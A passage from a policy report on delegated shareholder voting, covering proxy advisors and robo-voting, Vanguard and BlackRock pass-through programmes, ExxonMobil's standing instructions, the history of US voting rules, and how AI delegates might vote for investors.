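The customers themselves voted very consistently. Someone who supported one randomly chosen social or environmental proposal was 48 percentage points more likely than someone who opposed it to support another at a different company the next year. The voter's identity explained 65% of the variation in individuals' votes, and the proposal explained only 3%. An AI delegate might therefore predict many people's votes from a few earlier ones. But the consistency may also mean that people pay little attention to individual proposals. If so, a delegate that copied their past votes would not vote as they would if they were informed.

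Investors who vote may also differ from those who don't. At the average fund, only 8.2% of investors cast any votes on shares they held directly during the three years. To test whether non-voters had different views, Zytnick used companies' decisions about whether to mail paper ballots, which affect turnout but apparently not opinions. Adjusting for who voted barely changed individuals' support for management, which stayed between 86% and 88%. That test was preliminary and covered all types of proposal, so it is weaker evidence about views on social issues.

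The mismatch arises partly because investors know little about how their funds vote. Investors with more money in a fund were more likely to share its views, which suggests that people look into a fund's voting when they have more at stake. Funds do differ systematically. In *The Party Structure of Mutual Funds*, Bubb and Catan found that two dimensions, shareholder rights and how to deal with management, explain most of funds' votes, and that funds form three "parties". But Matsusaka and Shu point out that some of this apparent ideology may come from the advisors, because a fund that copies ISS appears to share ISS's views.

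### What busy investors would do without the default

Stuckey (2013) argued in testimony to a US House committee that studying a ballot isn't worth the cost to fund managers except in contested elections and similarly important votes. If so, judging a default only against careful research is unfair, because fund managers wouldn't do that research for most votes. The realistic alternatives are to vote uninformed, back management or abstain.

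The regression estimates for lobbying proposals allow a rough comparison. Informed funds supported 13% of these proposals. The support rate of uninformed funds without an advisor differed from that by 13 percentage points, that of Glass Lewis customers by 9 and that of ISS customers by 27. A fund that always backed management would have opposed virtually all of these proposals, so its rate would also have differed by about 13 points. On proposals to let shareholders act without a meeting, ISS customers were about as far from the informed rate as uninformed funds were, and Glass Lewis customers were much closer. The same default can therefore do better than an uninformed vote on one type of proposal and worse on another.

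A theoretical argument also supports backing management. Buechel assumes in *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?* that the board knows at least as much as any single shareholder. Each shareholder then does best to approve the board's proposal without doing research. An advisor can improve the result if shareholders see its recommendation before deciding whether to investigate, because a disagreement with the board can prompt some of them to research the proposal. Robo-voting removes this benefit, since the disagreement prompts no research. Even a well-informed board may have interests of its own, especially in votes on executives' pay.

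Abstaining leaves the decision to people who may know more. In the jury calculation, the majority was right more often when 20 uninformed voters abstained than when they all copied one source. The SEC considered a rule in 2019 that would have disabled pre-filled votes on contested items, as the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* explains. Abstention would then have become the default. But the investors who still vote might be a few large holders with goals of their own. Mergers also usually need approval from a set percentage of all outstanding shares, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against.

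If an AI model can read a ballot for a few cents and apply the investor's own goals, a standard policy would have to serve that investor better than the model does, not just better than an uninformed vote.

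## What investors do when they are offered their own vote

A fund can ask its investors what they want instead of guessing. BlackRock began offering pass-through voting to large clients in January 2022, and Vanguard opened a programme for individuals in 2023.

### How a fund splits its votes

Vanguard's *Investor Choice* web page lists five voting policies. An investor can follow each company's board or the fund's own policy. Egan-Jones, a smaller rival of ISS and Glass Lewis, supplies a "wealth-focused" policy that opposes environmental and social proposals unless they directly add to the company's revenue. Glass Lewis supplies an ESG policy, which reflects its view that more disclosure on such matters can reduce a company's risks. The fifth option is mirror voting. If an investor doesn't choose a policy, the fund votes their portion under its own.

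Suppose a fund holds 1,000,000 shares in a company, and investors with 4% of the fund's money have picked a policy. A shareholder proposal asks the company for a climate report. The board and the fund's own policy both oppose it, and 20% of the other shareholders' votes support it. If investors choose in roughly the proportions that Vanguard reported for 2026, the fund votes like this:

| Investors' choice | Shares | Votes for | Votes against |
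|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 960,000 | 0 | 960,000 |
| Fund's own policy | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Company's board | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mirror voting | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,200 | 994,800 |

If the fund's own policy had favoured the report, the fund would have cast 975,200 votes for it. So the team that writes and applies that policy still controls 97% of the votes. Mirror voting doesn't change the percentages if it copies the other votes accurately. Vanguard copies the votes Broadridge has received by a cutoff, generally the day before the meeting, so it misses any that arrive later.

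BlackRock offers institutional clients 16 voting policies, including policies for Catholic investors and public pension funds, as well as the benchmark policies of ISS and Glass Lewis. A client can therefore take its vote back from BlackRock and give it to a proxy advisor, and BlackRock counts this as exercising choice. Clients with separate accounts can also decide individual items, but an investor in a pooled fund normally picks one policy that applies to every company and topic.

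### Growth in eligibility and growth in interest

Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had grown more than sixfold in a year, to 507,000 investors with $151 billion. The programme also opened to many more people over that year. The table compares the number of participants with the number of eligible investors, using that announcement, the web page and the programme's annual report, Vanguard (2025).

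| Year | Eligible investors | Participants | Uptake by investors | Eligible assets | Participating assets | Uptake by assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% | $35bn | $0.63bn | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% | $132–147bn | $2–3bn | 1.4–2.3% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% | $264bn | $9bn | 3.4% |
| 2026 | 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% | $4tn | $151bn | 3.8% |

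The 2024 row shows ranges because the annual report gives two different sets of asset figures for that year. The share of eligible investors who take part has stayed close to 2%. At the 2025 rate, 22 million eligible investors would have produced about 450,000 participants, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase came from opening the programme to more people. The rest may be due to easier sign-up rather than stronger interest. According to Vanguard, Broadridge gave investors a simpler way to sign up in March 2026 through ProxyVote.com, where tens of millions of people already vote the shares they own directly. However, many of the newly eligible investors had only a few months to respond, which may have held uptake down.

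Ease of use seems to affect uptake a good deal. In 2025, investors who held the funds in Vanguard's own accounts could pick a policy inside an account they already used, and they signed up about 9% of their eligible assets. Other investors had the same funds and the same choice of policies, but the figures imply that they signed up only about 1.5%. Part of the gap may exist because people who open an account with Vanguard pay more attention to their funds.

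The new participants include nearly 80 employers and other sponsors of retirement plans, which joined on behalf of more than a million people. A sponsor's choice adds another layer of delegation, and the employees whose savings are in the fund may not know that anyone has chosen a policy.

BlackRock's uptake is much higher but has also stayed flat. In June 2022, clients with $530 billion of the $2.3 trillion in eligible assets took part, or 23%, according to Markets Media's *BlackRock Expands Voting Choice to More Clients* (2022). Four years later, it was $923 billion of $3.96 trillion, again 23%. Uptake among institutions may still have risen, because BlackRock added more than three million individual accounts in 2024. If few of those investors signed up, a larger share of institutional assets must have done so.

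Institutions have better reasons to take part than individuals. A pension fund makes one decision about billions of dollars, and may already have a voting policy and an advisor to apply it. An individual makes the same decision about a few thousand dollars, so rational apathy applies to picking a policy much as it does to reading a ballot, although the individual only has to pick once.

More investors will soon have the option. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that Broadridge counted over 900 funds with pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. *Vanguard expands shareholder voting service* (Sebastian, 2026) describes the addition of four funds in November, and Vanguard plans to include all its US equity index funds in 2027. The number of participants will therefore probably keep rising even if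 uptake stays near 2%.

### What the participants chose

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| Fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | n/a | n/a | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror voting | n/a | n/a | 0.5% | 1% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | n/a | n/a |

Much of the decline in the ESG policy's share comes from adding ordinary funds to the programme, rather than from investors turning away from ESG. The 2023 programme had only three funds, and one of them was an ESG fund. In 2025, 80% of the participating money in that fund still followed the ESG policy, compared with 11% to 16% in the other seven funds.

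These percentages are also shares of money, although Vanguard sometimes describes them as shares of investors. Someone with $5 million counts fifty times as much as someone with $100,000. Among participants with Vanguard accounts in 2025, those with less than $100,000 chose the ESG policy for 40% of their money and the wealth-focused one for 8%. For those with more than $5 million, the figures were 13% and 30%. A count of people would show much more support for ESG. Weighting by money is normal in shareholder voting, but it makes the figures a poor guide to what the typical investor wants.

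In Vanguard's programme in 2026, 28% of the participating money was voted under the fund's own policy, as it would have been anyway. The other 72% comes to about $109 billion, or 2.7% of the eligible assets, and just over half of that was voted as companies' boards recommended. If Vanguard's eligible funds held 8% of a company, the programme would redirect about 0.2% of the company's votes, which would matter only in an extremely close election.

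Investors express much more interest in voting when surveyed than they show when offered the chance. In a Vanguard survey, more than 80% said that asset managers should consider their preferences when voting, and 57% said they were interested in joining a voting programme. If 57% of the four million investors eligible in 2025 had joined, the programme would have had 2.3 million participants instead of 82,000. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and some of those who did may not have held an eligible fund or known that they held one.

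It is hard to tell how the other 98% feel about the default, which is the fund's own policy. They may be content with it, unaware of the offer or uninterested. The choices of those who took part can't settle this, because investors who like the default have little reason to sign up to choose it. Many participants chose it anyway, which suggests that it has real support, but probably not that everyone who stayed silent approves of it.

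### When a choice of vote helps investors and when it hurts them

Even if every investor took up the offer, the fund's votes might not get better. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023), a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper that has since been revised, compares three systems: the fund casts every vote, investors choose between delegating and voting themselves, or all investors must vote for themselves.

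In the main version of the model, one fund owns a whole company on behalf of investors with equal stakes. If a proposal passes, it is equally likely to raise or lower the value of each stake by 1. Investor $i$ also gains or loses a private value $x_i$, for example because they care about pollution. The fund manager's information is right with probability $p$, and the investors have none. Each investor must therefore decide whether to vote on their own preference or rely on the manager's information.

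Take an investor with a positive $x_i$. If they keep their vote, they support the proposal, and whenever their vote decides the result they gain $x_i$ on average, because the possible financial gain and loss cancel out. If they delegate, the manager approves the proposal half the time. Each approval is worth $2p-1$ in expected financial value, plus $x_i$. The investor does best to delegate when

$$\tfrac12(2p-1+x_i)\ge x_i,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad x_i\le 2p-1$$

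The same limit applies to investors with a negative $x_i$. The limit is 0.5 for a manager who is right 75% of the time. An investor with a private value of 0.3 expects 0.4 from delegating and 0.3 from voting, so they delegate. One with a private value of 0.8 expects 0.65 from delegating and 0.8 from voting, so they keep their vote.

Malenko and Malenko work through an example with five investors and such a manager. The table gives the average benefit per investor. The figures for compulsory voting follow from the model's formula.

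| Chance that an investor is moderate enough to delegate | Fund casts every vote | Investors may choose | Everyone has to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.103 |
| 30% | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.145 |

When preferences become stronger and moderates rarer, the result matches the manager's information only 76% of the time, down from 94%. Each investor who keeps their vote has their own good reason, but the other four then benefit less from that information. Stronger disagreement among investors, the usual argument for pass-through voting, can therefore make pass-through voting worse than letting the fund decide. The differences in this example are small, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size.

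The effect of polarisation depends on whose views become more extreme. If investors with strong views come to hold them more strongly while moderates stay moderate, the moderates keep delegating and the manager's information still influences the vote. In that case, giving investors a choice works better than full delegation once the strong views are strong enough. If those views are stronger still, compulsory voting works better than either.

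If information is free and investors share the same goal but differ in what they know, letting them choose whether to vote always helps. A pension fund that knows a local company well can vote for itself, while investors who know nothing can leave their votes with the manager. Investors would lose this benefit if everybody had to vote. A US bill called the INDEX Act would come close to requiring that, by making index funds collect voting instructions from their investors.

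If information is expensive, investors may not delegate their votes even to a manager who shares their goal. A manager who expects to cast few votes has less reason to study them, and investors have less reason to delegate to a manager who knows less. In the model, it is possible that nobody delegates and the manager learns nothing, even if all the investors would have been better off delegating. Choice can also make a biased manager worse, because the investors who disagree take their votes back and the manager then answers only to those who share the bias. A manager may still offer choice to stop clients from leaving, because fees depend on how much money stays in the fund.

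The model leaves out inattention. Its investors compare the two options before they delegate, whereas many of Vanguard's have probably never looked at them. With about 97% of the eligible votes still under the house policy, the programme can't have deprived Vanguard's funds of much information or brought many investors' preferences into the vote. The model's warnings are more relevant to BlackRock, where clients with 23% of eligible assets have made a choice.

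One extension of the model suggests that preferences and information would still conflict even if AI gave every investor information about every ballot. Suppose an honest manager announced what it knew and investors then cast their own votes. Moderates would follow the announcement and everyone else would follow their own preferences, so the result would be the same as under voting choice. The reasoning also holds if the announcement comes from an AI model that all the investors consult. Greater accuracy would help by persuading more investors. An assessment that was right 95% of the time would persuade those with private values of up to 0.9 instead of 0.5.

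### Standing instructions to follow the board

Companies have begun to collect votes from individuals who own shares directly. In September 2025, SEC staff told ExxonMobil that they would not recommend enforcement action against its plan to accept standing instructions, which apply to a shareholder's later votes until the shareholder changes them. Shareholders can instruct the company to vote as its board recommends. According to Sidley's *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* (2025), shareholders can apply the instruction to all votes or exclude special situations such as contested elections and mergers.

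The SEC had already asked for comments on the idea in 2010, as the law firm Skadden points out. SEC rules normally stop a proxy from lasting beyond one annual meeting, so the staff considered several safeguards important. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) lists them: only individual investors can join, they have to opt in, the company reminds them every year, and they can leave the program or override their standing instruction for any meeting.

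Companies justify such programmes by pointing to low turnout among individual investors. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter 2026) reports that about 30% of individual investors vote, compared with 77% of institutions. The SEC cited 91% for institutions in 2018, so the two counts may define institutions differently. ExxonMobil said, as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk, that individuals held nearly 40% of its shares and voted only a quarter of those.

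Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 ExxonMobil shareholders, who together hold over 3% of the company, had enrolled in the company's voting programme by 1 March 2026. They hold about 7.5% of the shares owned by individuals, which is twice the uptake of Vanguard's programme by assets. People who pick a company's shares may care more about its votes than people who buy an index fund. But nobody has reported how many enrolled shareholders were already voting with the board, so the gain in turnout could be much smaller than 3%.

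The first real test of the standing instructions came in May 2026, when ExxonMobil asked its shareholders to approve moving its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Proxy advisors and some investors had worried that the move would weaken shareholders' rights. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Investors Approve Texas Redomicile Plan* (2026) reports that it passed with 71.3% support. It would have passed without the standing instructions. If shareholders with 3% of the company had enrolled and would otherwise not have voted, support without them would have been about 70%.

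At the same meeting, New York City's police pension fund proposed adding voting options that did not depend on the board. The New York City Comptroller's Office, acting for the fund, objected that the programme assumes its members agree with the board on every item, and noted that individuals supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026) reports that the proposal failed with 23.5% of the vote. The board, which alone can change the programme's default, opposed the proposal, so members' standing instructions counted against it unless they overrode them.

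Goldman Sachs and Tesla got similar letters from the SEC staff in September 2026. Goldman has a clear reason to want more votes. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. Of every 100 shares, roughly 50 were voted in favour, 25 against and 25 not at all. If all the unvoted shares had been voted with the board, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 25%. If a tenth of them had, it would have fallen to 32%. Goldman's programme would therefore need far higher enrolment than ExxonMobil's to noticeably reduce such opposition. Goldman also plans to recruit employees and former partners, who together own more than 7.6% of its stock and may be easier to enrol.

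Tesla's version lets shareholders enrol at any time, and websites could later let them sign up for several companies at once. The SEC staff said that any company could follow the same design. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, notes that the approval came ahead of a delayed annual meeting and a possible vote on a merger with SpaceX. Shareholders who gave their instructions long before anyone proposed a merger might regret how their shares are voted on it.

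James McRitchie, an activist investor, called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that people should be able to give instructions that reflect their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on pay. Defenders reply that individuals mostly agree with boards. In Zytnick's data, they do across the ballot as a whole, but they disagree more on social and environmental proposals. An instruction to vote with the board therefore matches most people's views on routine items, but is least likely to match them when the board is defending its own position.

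On 8 October 2026 the SEC staff issued guidance on this dispute. As Hunter explains, a company that runs a programme doesn't have to offer instructions to vote against the board. With certain caveats, it may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. That third party could be a proxy advisor or a campaign group, and perhaps an AI recommender. Since offering such options is voluntary, companies have little reason to include an advisor that often opposes them. Few companies used these programmes in the 2026 voting season, so there is still little evidence on how shareholders respond.

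### Letting a small group of investors deliberate

Menus and standing instructions record what investors think without requiring them to learn anything. In an investor assembly, the fund would instead draw a few hundred of its investors by lot and pay them to study a question, hear experts on both sides and discuss it with one another. They would then advise the fund or decide how it votes. Members of a 200-person assembly would also have a reason to give the question their attention, since each would have one voice in 200 instead of one in millions.

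A fairly small group can represent millions of investors if its members are chosen at random. If 60% of all investors would favour a climate policy after studying it, a random group of 200 would produce a majority for it more than 99% of the time. If only 52% would favour it, the group would fail to produce a majority about three times in ten. An assembly is therefore reliable when investors lean clearly one way. It could easily give the wrong answer on a closely divided question, though that answer would go against the wishes of fewer investors.

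The voting-choice model offers some support for this approach. In the model, a manager who knew every investor's private value and cast all the votes could achieve the best result the available information allows. A poll alone might not reveal those values, because Malenko and Malenko expect people to exaggerate their views to influence the manager. Members of an assembly would have to explain their views to one another, which could make exaggeration harder but wouldn't rule it out.

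The fund would still have to decide whether members represent investors equally or in proportion to their money, and Vanguard's figures suggest that the choice would often matter on ESG. Some people would also decline the invitation. If only the kind of investor who already signs up for voting programmes accepted, the assembly would lose much of its advantage over those programmes. No assembly could go through every ballot of a large fund manager, but it could write rules for topics that come up often, which analysts or an AI system would then apply. Investors who disagreed with those rules would be in the same position as those who now disagree with the house policy, unless they could still choose another policy.

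### What this means for an AI delegate that investors set up once

Researchers have proposed AI delegates as a remedy for low uptake, but a delegate that investors have to set up would face the same problem. Vanguard's menu takes a few clicks, and about 2% of eligible investors use it. Telling a delegate one's views on pay, climate and takeovers would take longer. Offering the delegate inside an account people already use should help, but even there Vanguard's menu reached only 9% of assets. For most shares, the vote would still depend on what the fund does for people who never respond.

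A fund could instead create a delegate for every investor, using what it already knows about them. Some of that information is a weak guide to how they want to vote. In Vanguard's 2025 data, participants under 45 chose the ESG policy for 42% of their money, compared with 17% for older participants. Age clearly matters, but a delegate that assumed younger investors want ESG voting would still apply the wrong policy to 58% of their money. Even if it looked personal, it would also be a default that the investor had never chosen.

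Investors who choose a voting policy may not revisit their choice. Vanguard added the wealth-focused policy to its menu in 2025. The policy attracted 32% to 38% of the participating money in the three funds that joined the programme that year, compared with 12% to 18% in the four older funds, excluding the ESG fund. One likely reason is that many investors in the older funds chose before the policy existed and never looked at the menu again. The newer and older funds may also appeal to different people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

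An AI delegate would go out of date in more ways than a policy chosen from a menu. The investor's views may change, new kinds of proposal may appear, and the vendor may replace the delegate's model with one that applies the same instructions differently. Even Vanguard warns that three of its five policies require judgement and that the votes may not match what an investor expected. Before voting for investors, a delegate could show them how it would have voted on last year's ballots, and do so again whenever the model changes. That would tell them more than an annual reminder that their instruction is still in force.

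ExxonMobil's option to exclude contested elections and mergers suggests another safeguard. A delegate could vote on routine items and ask the investor about any that are unusually important or unlike anything covered at set-up. Most people won't answer, so investors would need to decide at the start whether the delegate should then abstain, follow the fund's policy or vote according to its best guess.

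Delegates could also let investors control their votes on one topic without taking over the rest. Today someone who cares only about animal welfare has to pick a policy that covers every topic or leave everything to the fund. Malenko and Malenko see an advantage in that restriction, because it discourages people with one strong opinion from taking back votes on which the manager knows more. A delegate could follow the investor on animal welfare and the manager on everything else. In terms of their model, most votes would still draw on the manager's information, but investors might take back far more votes on the topics that divide them most.

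## What four decades of rules did to delegated voting

The SEC now says explicitly that an index fund's manager may leave the votes to investors, copy other shareholders or not vote at all. For most of the previous 38 years, US regulators instead treated voting as part of a manager's job and let managers rely on outside advice. Critics of proxy advisors often claim that these two policies together produced robo-voting. If so, similar rules could lead managers to let AI cast their votes without checking them.

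### How voting became a duty

In a February 1988 letter to the retirement board of Avon Products, a cosmetics company, the US Labor Department, which oversees private pension plans, said that managing a plan's shares includes voting them. It repeated this in a later bulletin (Department of Labor, 1994). Managers therefore had to vote solely for the benefit of the plan's members. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020) reports that the department was responding to letters chief executives had sent one another during the takeover fights of the 1980s. Company pension plans often owned shares in other companies, so executives could have used their employees' pension votes to help each other.

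Private pension plans didn't have to publish their votes, so it is hard to tell how many changed their behaviour. The letter can't have created the market for voting advice, because Lux and colleagues date ISS's founding to 1985. ISS's first clients included public pension funds, which the department's rules don't cover. Its founder, Robert Monks, had earlier run the department's pension office, and in 1990 the department addressed its second letter on voting to him. The duty to vote and the business of voting advice therefore developed together, rather than one simply causing the other.

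The Department of Labor never accepted advice as a substitute for judgement. It wrote that a manager who follows someone else's directions on a vote, or delegates the vote, remains responsible for it. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2011) warned that plans' votes might not serve their economic interest. The department replied that plans must vote on proposals to change a company's state of incorporation, because such a change could affect shareholders' rights. ExxonMobil's later move to Texas was a change of this kind.

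The SEC applied the same idea to investment advisers in 2003. Its *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* requires an adviser with voting authority to adopt policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in clients' best interests. The adviser must also describe those policies to clients and tell them how to find out how it voted. A companion rule made mutual funds publish their votes.

The 2003 rule didn't require advisers to vote on everything, but its wording was easy to misread. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) quotes a paragraph in which the SEC wrote that the duty of care requires advisers to vote, and then that missing some votes wouldn't necessarily breach it. An adviser could decline to vote if the cost exceeded the expected benefit. Even so, Daly's speech, as the blog published it, describes "we will vote all proxies" as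 a nearly universal policy among advisers by 2026.

### How outside advice became a safe course

Suppose a fund manager runs a company's pension plan and also votes on that company's executive pay. If it votes against the executives' pay, it could lose the pension business. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Rules Regarding Proxy Voting By Investment Advisers*, a memo on the 2003 rule, suggests ways to keep such a conflict from influencing the vote. The manager could follow a policy set in advance that leaves it little discretion, or one based on a third party's recommendation.

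SEC staff made the second route easier in 2004, in letters to Egan-Jones in May and ISS in September. In the Egan-Jones letter, staff said an advisor could still count as independent even if it sold governance advice to the companies it covered. The ISS letter let managers check an advisor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest instead of looking for a conflict in each vote. A manager could therefore avoid blame for its own conflict by following an advisor that might also have one.

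Daly concedes that the SEC gave managers "something of a road map" for outsourcing votes and was slow to react when they used it for ordinary votes too. The letters dealt only with conflicts of interest and didn't tell managers to follow an advisor on every item. But a manager already paying for advice on its conflicted votes could use it for all the others at little extra cost, and would look more consistent for doing so.

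### What happened when the safe harbour went

In September 2018 SEC staff withdrew both letters. Matsusaka and Shu found that robo-voting still stayed roughly stable from 2013 to 2021, which suggests that the letters were not its main cause. *Proxy Advisors Under Artificial Intelligence* (Iwasaki 2025) cites law professor Paul Rose's count of 114 institutional investors, managing over $5 trillion, that in 2020 still voted almost exactly as an advisor recommended. Of these, 86% followed ISS.

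The withdrawal is a weak test, however, because it changed little in practice. Staff guidance from 2014 still accepted the use of proxy advisors, and so did the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2019). The 2019 guidance includes the duty to investigate that the SEC restated in 2026, and it tells managers to review how their advisor deals with conflicts. It also allows a manager and its client to agree to limit or remove the manager's voting authority. Official permission not to vote therefore predates the December 2026 guidance by more than seven years, and many managers kept voting.

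In July 2020 the SEC turned to the advisors themselves. It classed their advice as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes, which normally brings heavy filing requirements. To avoid those requirements, an advisor had to disclose its conflicts of interest. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it also had to let the company see its advice no later than clients did, and give clients a way to read the company's response before they voted. The SEC also warned that leaving out material facts about an advisor's methods, sources or conflicts could make its advice misleading.

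A supplement issued the same day dealt with robo-voting directly. It asked managers to consider whether clients should know that the manager votes automatically, and what the manager would do if a company published new information after the platform had filled in the ballot but before the deadline.

The two further conditions on advisors were due to apply from December 2021. SEC staff said in June 2021 that they wouldn't enforce the rule, and the SEC repealed both conditions in July 2022. Appeals courts disagreed about whether that repeal was lawful. In a separate case, *Institutional Shareholder Services v. SEC*, a federal court in Washington held in 2024 that an advisor doesn't "solicit" votes by giving clients advice they have paid for, which removed the basis for the whole rule. The appeals court agreed in July 2025. The courts read "soliciting" votes as trying to obtain them for a particular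 outcome, and an advisor has no stake in which side wins.

We can't learn much from the 2020 rule about whether stricter regulation of advisors improves votes, because its main conditions never took effect as planned. But the ruling narrows the SEC's options for AI. A vendor whose system only answers its clients' questions about a ballot would probably not be soliciting votes either, though a company or activist that used AI to persuade shareholders to vote its way probably would be.

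### Texas, the White House and the antitrust authorities

Texas passed a law in June 2025 that would have made proxy advisors disclose when they based a recommendation on nonfinancial considerations, such as social goals, and when they gave clients conflicting advice on the same item. The second requirement could have covered an AI vendor that advises each client under a different policy. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and on 29 August, three days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against its enforcement. *Key Issues for Companies and Activist Investors Heading into the 2026 Proxy* (Berchem, Clayton and Flannery) reports that in November the state's attorney general gave up trying to revive the law. The injunction isn't a final ruling, but it kept Texas from testing whether such disclosure changes votes.

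The executive order of December 2025 told the SEC's chairman to consider requiring advisors to register as investment advisers and to disclose more about their methods and conflicts. Registration would not be new to ISS, which already files the SEC's disclosure form for registered advisers. The order also raised the issue of whether managers breach their duty to clients by following advice based on nonfinancial goals. The most far-reaching issue it raised is whether managers that use the same advisor form a "group". Investors who act together and hold more than 5% of a company have to disclose their holdings, so treating these managers as a group could burden thousands of them that have never spoken to one another.

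Other authorities have targeted the advisors' market power. Florida sued both firms in November 2025 under its antitrust and consumer protection laws. Berchem and colleagues also describe an antitrust inquiry by a US House committee and reports of another by the Federal Trade Commission. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew its 1987 letter promising not to sue ISS. Law360 reports that the department signalled possible enforcement action, but the withdrawal does not prove a violation.

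The timing of the recent changes in the market only partly suggests that this pressure caused them. Glass Lewis announced the end of its house recommendations in October 2025, two months before the executive order. By then it had already fought the Texas law, which may have influenced the decision, but clients had also complained about uniform advice for years. JPMorgan's asset managers dropped their advisors less than a month after the order, but the bank's chief executive had criticised the advisors long before it.

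### Permission not to vote

The December 2026 guidance mostly restates what the SEC said in 2019, but applies it to funds that track an index or follow a formula. The SEC says a manager and one of these funds can agree that the manager won't vote at all, even on mergers. It also says the manager should consider whether voting fits the client's objectives. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said voting every share had become "almost an unwritten rule", Almazora reports.

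If a contract gives a manager broad discretion and doesn't mention voting, though, the SEC treats the authority to vote as implied. To stop voting, the manager must disclose the change and get the client's informed consent, which can be implicit in some circumstances. For a mutual fund, the board gives that consent, so the fund's investors may have no say in whether anyone votes the shares the fund holds.

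Refusing to vote could leave some companies unable to hold a valid meeting. The SEC cites an estimate by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum (the minimum share of votes that must be present) if index funds did not vote. Voting "abstain" avoids this because abstentions usually count towards the quorum.

Mirror voting also counts towards the quorum, but it gives everyone else's votes more weight. The three largest index managers cast about 25% of the votes at large US companies, according to Lux and colleagues. If all three mirrored the others, the remaining 75% would decide the result, and each of those votes would count a third more. Robo-voters with 2% of all votes would then have as much influence as if they had 2.7%. A rule meant to reduce dependence on proxy advisors could therefore slightly increase the influence of investors who automatically follow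 their advice.

### Europe and Japan

The European Union has focused on disclosure by advisors. A 2017 directive requires them to publish their methods and explain how they manage conflicts of interest. An industry group also supervises a voluntary code alongside the EU's markets regulator. Japan relies on a stewardship code that investors choose to sign. Under the code, investors should not depend mechanically on advisors and, since 2020, should disclose which advisor they use and how they use it.

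Neither approach stops an investor from copying every recommendation, but Japan's would make copying easier to see than it is in the US, where funds need not name their advisor. Iwasaki notes that India goes further than either by requiring advisors to register, with procedures for companies to comment and complain.

### Did the duty and the safe harbour cause robo-voting?

The claim is that rules made managers vote when they would rather not have, and that the 2004 letters made copying an advisor the safest way to do it. The best support for the first part is what managers say. Daly often hears that they feel compelled to vote on matters they consider unimportant. Some managers that trade by formula consider most votes irrelevant to their strategy but vote anyway because it seems "safer" than abstaining. These managers would save money if regulators relaxed the duty, so they have a reason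 to stress its burden. Still, rational apathy predicts that a small manager left to itself wouldn't vote, so something must have pushed it to.

Voting records can't show how the 2003 rule changed mutual funds' voting, because the records begin with the same package of rules. Shu estimates that robo-voting among ISS customers roughly doubled between 2006 and 2017. This could be a slow response to the rules, but two other changes in those years could also explain it. Say-on-pay votes gave managers thousands of extra decisions starting in 2011, and index funds, which have little reason to research votes, grew quickly.

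Most of the hedge funds, banks and other institutions that Iliev and Lowry studied didn't vote on executive pay at all in 2025, and the small ones that voted mostly backed management. Many of these institutions are registered advisers, so the 2003 rule applies to them if they have voting authority. If a duty to vote led directly to robo-voting, far more of them would probably have voted and followed ISS.

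Publicity may explain part of the difference. Mutual funds have had to publish all their votes since 2003, while the other institutions have to publish only their votes on pay, and only those cast since July 2023. A fund that abstains or always backs management can expect questions from clients and journalists, while a fund that follows an advisor can cite the recommendation to explain its votes. Mutual funds also differ in other ways, such as having boards that oversee their voting, so this explanation needs more evidence too.

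The rules probably got many mutual funds to vote that otherwise wouldn't have, and gave them a respectable reason to follow an advisor. There is much less evidence that the 2004 letters were essential. Funds kept copying advisors' recommendations after the letters were withdrawn, and cheap advice and software that fills in the ballot would encourage copying even without a safe harbour.

The December 2026 guidance allows a better test because it targets passive funds and leaves active ones much as they were. Researchers could compare the two kinds of fund at the same manager, before and after the change. If robo-voting persisted because funds felt obliged to vote, passive funds that used to copy ISS should increasingly abstain, mirror other shareholders' votes or stop voting, while active funds carry on as before. The first full year of voting under the guidance will run from July 2027 to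 June 2028.

### Who is responsible for an AI's vote

US law has no special rules for AI voting agents, so managers who use them have the same duties as managers who use proxy advisors. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that Atkins reminded managers they remain responsible for their votes when they use an advisor. The SEC's reasoning would also apply if the advisor were a machine. The table applies the current rules to four arrangements.

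| Arrangement | Who owes the duty | What the manager has to review | What the manager has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
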